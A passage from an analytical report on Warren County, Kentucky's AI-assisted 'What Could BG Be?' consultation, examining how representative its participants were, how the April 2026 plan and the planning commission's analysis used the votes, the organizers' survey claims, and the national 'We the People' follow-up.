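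Ford drew a more practical conclusion, asking StateScoop why people rush to find something to disagree about when there is so much work to do on the things they agree on. The results partly support him. Officials who mostly hear from opponents of particular projects now have a long list of ideas that few participants objected to in principle, which helps them decide what to study first.

Gorman gave Woodruff and Carlson another explanation for the agreement, which was that the ideas were anonymous, so people couldn't reject one for coming from a neighbor whose politics they disliked. This is plausible, but the consultation can't confirm it because all the ideas were anonymous. To test it, the organizers would have had to show some participants the same ideas with names or party labels attached.

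### Did the participants represent the county?

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, objected in MIT Technology Review that people who choose to take part can't stand in for the whole public. Fishkin developed deliberative polling, in which a random sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups before giving opinions. Archon Fung, who studies democratic participation at Harvard, found the turnout impressive but warned that the participants might be skewed like the audience at a public meeting, which tends to be older, better educated and more likely to own homes than the general population.

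A large turnout doesn't fix this problem. Suppose half of a county's adults own their homes and half rent, and 90% of owners and 50% of renters support an idea. Its true support is 70%. If four-fifths of the people who vote on it are owners, the result will be 82%, which is enough to put it among the high-consensus ideas. The result will still be about 82% if ten times as many people vote in the same mix. A random sample of 400 adults would usually come within five points of the true figure, if nearly everyone in it answered.

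The organizers defend the consultation by pointing to their outreach and to the county's usual meetings and hearings, which draw fewer than 200 people, also self-selected. A county representative told NACo that volunteers canvassed to make the participants "as representative as possible." Narayanan told Horowitz that the participants' diversity mattered even more than their number.

Fishkin and the organizers are making different comparisons. The consultation was almost certainly a better way to hear from people who never come to meetings, since it reached about 40 times as many people and let them answer at any hour. But it is a weaker measure of what the county's residents think than a good random survey of a few hundred people, which is the kind of evidence needed for claims such as "80% of residents agree". The consultation data show only that 80% of the votes on an idea, from the few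 hundred people who happened to see it, were in favor.

Nobody can measure the skew, because the website stored no demographic data. That protected people's privacy and may have reassured some of the immigrants the organizers hoped to reach. But Polis lets organizers collect such data anonymously by adding what Gelauff calls "meta-statements," cards on which people agree or disagree with a statement about themselves. Cards such as "I rent my home" and "I live outside the city limits" would have let the organizers compare participants with census figures and check whether renters and homeowners wanted the same things, though only among those who chose to answer.

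## What did local government do with the results?

The public report left local leaders with 3,940 short ideas and no policies. Beth Simone Noveck, a Northeastern University professor who studies public participation in government, said in MIT Technology Review in April 2025 that the leaders needed to develop these 140-character ideas into policies and explain to residents why they were adopting some and not others. By late 2026, the leaders had made progress on the policies but had explained very little about their choices.

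### From the public report to the Fiscal Court

That April, Ford told StateScoop that work on the long-term roadmap was just beginning. A month later, Gorman and Green wrote in the Washington Examiner that the results were "now guiding Bowling Green's long-term plans." This claim was premature because the volunteers had not yet written their recommendations.

According to the timeline in Warren County's vision document, the pillar groups spent the summer and fall of 2025 reviewing the public's ideas alongside their own, and submitted reports that winter. Innovation Engine then combined the eight reports into one plan. A six-member steering committee guided the work: Gorman and his deputy, Mayor Alcott and another city representative, one member from the City-County Planning Commission and one from the Chamber of Commerce. They presented the plan to the Warren County Fiscal Court, the county's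 governing body, on April 30, 2026. The organizers had promised recommendations by late 2025. The groups' reports were close to on time, but the combined plan was about four months late.

An idea from the website therefore had to pass two rounds of selection, first by a pillar group and then by Innovation Engine and the committee. The plan doesn't include the groups' reports, so a resident whose idea is missing can't tell who dropped it or why.

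The plan does name the members of each group. The tourism group includes Dore Hunt, the dairy farmer who told Woodruff and Carlson that BG 2050 had made her want to speak up again. Joining the group may have influenced her more than the website did.

The plan has nine "priority initiatives":

1. Tell a consistent story about the region, with a shared message for tourism, business and recruitment.
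2. Attract new types of workers, such as founders, freelancers and people in creative industries.
3. Support startups with investment funds, incubators, accelerators and shared labs.
4. Invest in education at every age, including a universal system of childcare and early learning.
5. Build career pathways into teaching, healthcare and the trades, with extra help for groups such as refugees, veterans and people with criminal records.
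6. Plan land use, housing and infrastructure together, while protecting farmland and historic areas.
7. Develop the riverfront, more music venues, a larger convention center and hotel, a children's museum, an indoor sports complex and a place on the Kentucky Bourbon Trail.
8. Consider health in all policies, and improve access to food and medical care.
9. Carry out the rest in five-year cycles, with milestones after one year and three.

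The plan's first eight initiatives follow the subjects of the pillar groups, which the organizers had chosen before the consultation, more closely than they follow the 12 topics in the public report. For example, residents submitted 370 ideas on public safety and services, but no pillar group covered that subject and the plan has no initiative on it.

The plan gives no vote count or agreement rate for any of its recommendations. Its only figures from the consultation are totals, such as the number of participants. It also lacks cost estimates, and the volunteers want milestones but haven't set any yet. Presenting the plan to the Fiscal Court did not commit the county to paying for it.

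### How does the plan compare with the votes?

Many of the popular ideas are in the plan, but some prominent ones are not.

| Idea | Response in the consultation | April 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| More medical specialists | Nearly unanimous support | Recruit them, especially in endocrinology, obstetrics, gynecology and mental health |
| Riverfront redevelopment | Over 80% positive, according to Gorman | Included, with restaurants, bars, music and recreation |
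| Preserving historic buildings | Nearly unanimous support | Define historic areas, protect them through zoning and fund restoration |
| Training graduates with local industries | 52 agree, 0 disagree | Expand internships and apprenticeships |
| Stormwater infrastructure by the Barren River | 52 agree, 0 disagree | Not mentioned |
| Less traffic on Scottsville Road | High consensus in early results | Not mentioned |
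| Shops and restaurants on the north side | Broad support | Not mentioned |
| Recreational marijuana, a fairness ordinance, more private education options | Divided | Not mentioned |

A match between the votes and the plan doesn't prove that the votes influenced the plan. The public health group included people from local hospitals and clinics, who would have known about the shortage of specialists without the online consultation.

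The omission of Scottsville Road is harder to understand. Traffic there was already a complaint in the 2018 civic assembly. It was among the high-consensus subjects that Narayanan gave Horowitz in March 2025, and it had its own heading in Polygraph's public report. The infrastructure group included a member from the state's transportation agency. Yet the plan doesn't mention congestion on any road. Its transportation proposals are mostly alternatives to driving, such as greenways and shuttles for shift workers, which might relieve some traffic. Flooding also had a heading in the public report and is missing from the plan. Residents who voted on traffic and flooding might reasonably wonder why the plan omits them, though a 25-year vision doesn't have to cover every road and drain, and the county can still address both subjects in its comprehensive plan.

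Leaving out the contested ideas is easier to defend, because the volunteers were looking for a shared vision and a county can't legalize marijuana on its own. But the plan doesn't include these reasons or any others, so it still fails the second half of Noveck's test.

The plan offers no evidence that residents asked for some of its recommendations. Its case for the convention center is economic (hotel bookings, downtown spending and a higher profile). So is its case for the Bourbon Trail, which is meant to attract people visiting Nashville. Residents may well like both. Innovation Engine published the ideas and votes, so the plan could have included the relevant results next to each proposal.

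The plan also recommends expanding the "Co/CREATE Talent database." CREATE is a regional program for entrepreneurs, and its programs director, Buddy Steen, was a member of the economic development group. The WKU Herald, Western Kentucky University's student newspaper, describes CREATE as a client of Innovation Engine, which helped decide which recommendations to keep. The plan doesn't mention this relationship. The database may still be a good idea, and it isn't surprising that people who work on startups recommended more support for them.

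### What was already under way?

Officials cite the riverfront most often as an example, but the county was working on it before the consultation. Gorman told NACo that there had already been many planning sessions about Riverfront Park, and that the results helped "affirm and refine" the project. With evidence of public support, the county was moving "full steam ahead."

The consultation seems to have added to the project. NACo reports that the county is exploring an amphitheater there for outdoor concerts because of the feedback. Gorman also told Google Cloud that the county had been able to use the data to start talking to the federal government about funding. Neither account includes whether the county received any money, and exploring an amphitheater is only an early step toward building one.

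Jigsaw wrote that within a month of the consultation's close, local leaders, including the planning commission and a dean at the community college, "began plans to take action" on the results. The public report came out two days before that month ended, and Jigsaw doesn't describe any of the plans. The planning commission did make substantial use of the votes, but not until the following winter.

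### Turning votes into a comprehensive plan

The commission is writing a new comprehensive plan, which guides zoning decisions and public investment and so has more practical importance than the vision presented in April. To prepare, commission staff and Innovation Engine reorganized the consultation data under the headings that such plans use, including housing, transportation and land use. They published the result in April 2026 as the *Community Preferences Analysis*.

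They first read the votes alongside the pillar groups' discussions and draft initiatives, and grouped related ideas. They then applied what they call a Consensus Index, which measures how evenly support or opposition is spread across clusters of respondents, rather than an idea's overall popularity. They sorted each group of ideas into one of three categories: broad support, shared opposition or polarization. Finally, they assigned the ideas to sections of the comprehensive plan.

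This addresses a weakness of the public report, whose overall agreement rates could hide a split between groups of voters. It's an improvement, but difficult to check. The published method doesn't include a formula, the number of clusters or the cutoffs between categories, and the main findings are reported in words ("strong support," "mixed reactions") rather than percentages.

Another difficulty is that combining the votes with the pillar groups' discussions could give less weight to ideas that were popular on the website but that no volunteer raised. The analysts gave "special attention" to ideas that came up both on the website and in the discussions. Pillar group members also sit on the committee that reviews the analysis. If the aim is to learn what the wider public wants, it would be better to report the votes separately first.

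The analysts found that residents generally support growth but want sewers, drainage and other infrastructure in place before new development. Residents very strongly supported protecting farmland and green space, and a wider range of housing, including starter homes. Walkability was one of the clearest priorities in the data, and traffic on Scottsville Road was one of the most immediate concerns. People liked the idea of passenger trains to Nashville but were less enthusiastic about high-speed rail and flying cars. They clearly opposed more billboards along Interstate 65.

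The findings also suggest how support changes when an idea involves tradeoffs, which the overall agreement rates did not show. Support for bike lanes and trails became more mixed when projects required major tax increases or took a lot away from drivers. Most people wanted more affordable housing, but they disagreed about rent regulation, mandates and tax-based solutions. They favored solar power and energy efficiency, but preferred incentives to universal requirements. The high agreement in the public report therefore probably overstates how easy it would be to agree on actual policies.

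On several points, the analysis fits the April plan well. Residents strongly supported startup accelerators, museums and family-friendly indoor attractions, for example. On others there is some tension:

- Residents gave only mild support to general "tech" language and tended to dislike branding Bowling Green as an "AI capital." The plan doesn't use that label, but two of its nine initiatives focus heavily on startups and new industries, with shared labs for AI and robotics.
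- They wanted the riverfront to put nature first, with paddling and walking paths. The plan includes outdoor recreation too, but it describes a "major destination" full of restaurants, bars and music.
- Large entertainment projects drew mixed reactions, while the plan has a long list of places for visitors. The summary of the analysis doesn't mention a convention center or the Bourbon Trail, so it can't settle whether residents want those two.

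The timing may explain some of these differences. The pillar groups had already submitted their reports when the analysis was finished, and the final plan came out only three weeks later.

In its summer 2026 newsletter, the Warren County Planning Commission wrote that staff and Innovation Engine were drafting goals and objectives with members of the pillar groups. It expected to hold a new round of public meetings and online surveys from August to the end of the year. It expected the comprehensive plan to be ready by the end of 2027, when it will replace the current one, Focus 2030. On that schedule, the consultation had not yet changed the county's land use policy in late 2026, almost two years after voting opened. The commission can use the new round to ask about specific places and trade-offs, which it couldn't do in the first.

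### Jigsaw's surveys

The organizers' evidence of success comes mostly from surveys that Jigsaw ran after the consultation. Jigsaw's guide reports that 90% of the local leaders who responded felt they understood what the community wanted better, and that they estimated the report had saved them an average of 28 days of reviewing public input by hand. Google Cloud reports that 83% of the residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, a case study written partly with AI, reports that 96% of local leaders said the report made it easier to represent their community.

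None of these accounts gives the number of people who answered. If the 90% and the 96% come from the same group of leaders, with normal rounding, the group had at least 48 people (43 of 48 is 90%, and 46 of 48 is 96%), a reasonable share of the roughly 100 volunteers in BG 2050. But different numbers of people may have answered each question. The 83% can't be used to estimate a number in the same way, and it isn't clear how Jigsaw chose the residents it surveyed.

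Jigsaw also asked participants whether they were satisfied with the process and felt heard, but its guide doesn't include those results. They would be more useful than the 83% figure, which is only a prediction about a plan that did not yet exist.

The 28 days is an estimate too, since nobody sorted the ideas by hand to compare. At 140 characters each, 3,940 ideas come to at most about 100,000 words, which one person could read in a day or two. Sorting them at a minute each would take about 66 hours, or eight working days. Writing summaries would add to that, and Google Cloud's version of the figure also covers visualization and report writing, so 28 days isn't absurd. But Sensemaker shortened only one step in a process that took more than a year. People at Polygraph and Innovation Engine did much of the visualization and report writing, and the pillar groups still needed the summer and fall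 to review the results.

### Awards and a national version

"What Could BG Be?" has been well received outside Kentucky. In 2026 the National Association of Counties (NACo) named BG 2050 the best entry in the planning category of its Achievement Awards. The award is recognition from other county governments, but it came before the county had finished the comprehensive plan. NACo's article about the winner quotes only Gorman and a county representative.

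In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Using AI to Build Shared Context for Governing*, Stephen Goldsmith, a Harvard professor and former mayor of Indianapolis, is also positive about Bowling Green, naming it as a city that uses AI to collect, analyze and act on what residents tell it. He argues that cities should next show how individual government actions relate to feedback from particular communities. Bowling Green hasn't done this, although it has most of what it would need. Each recommendation in the plan could have linked to the ideas behind it and the votes on them.

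Jigsaw has taken the concept national with "We the People," a joint project with the Napolitan Institute. The institute's founder, the pollster Scott Rasmussen, told KET, Kentucky's public television network, that Jigsaw's work in Bowling Green inspired it. According to KET's *"What Could BG Be" Goes Nationwide*, the project began in September 2025 with about 2,500 Americans from all 435 congressional districts. They answered open-ended questions, such as what freedom means to them. AI then asked follow-up questions, and participants could see and react to each other's answers. The organizers planned a final report for July 4, 2026, the country's 250th birthday.

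Anyone could join the Bowling Green consultation, but Rasmussen said the team chose participants for the national project at random and made sure they were representative by age, race, party, education and other characteristics. This difference answers critics of the local project. Rasmussen also admitted at a November 2025 event in the city that the team had made mistakes, though the local television report, WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, 'We the People' project*, doesn't specify them.

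At the same event, Brett Guthrie, the area's congressman, said the project helps lawmakers understand their districts. With 2,500 people, it averages fewer than six per district, too few to tell a lawmaker much about any one of them. A sample of that size can give a fair picture of national opinion, but a lawmaker who wanted to know what south-central Kentucky thinks would learn more from Bowling Green's data, even though its participants were self-selected.
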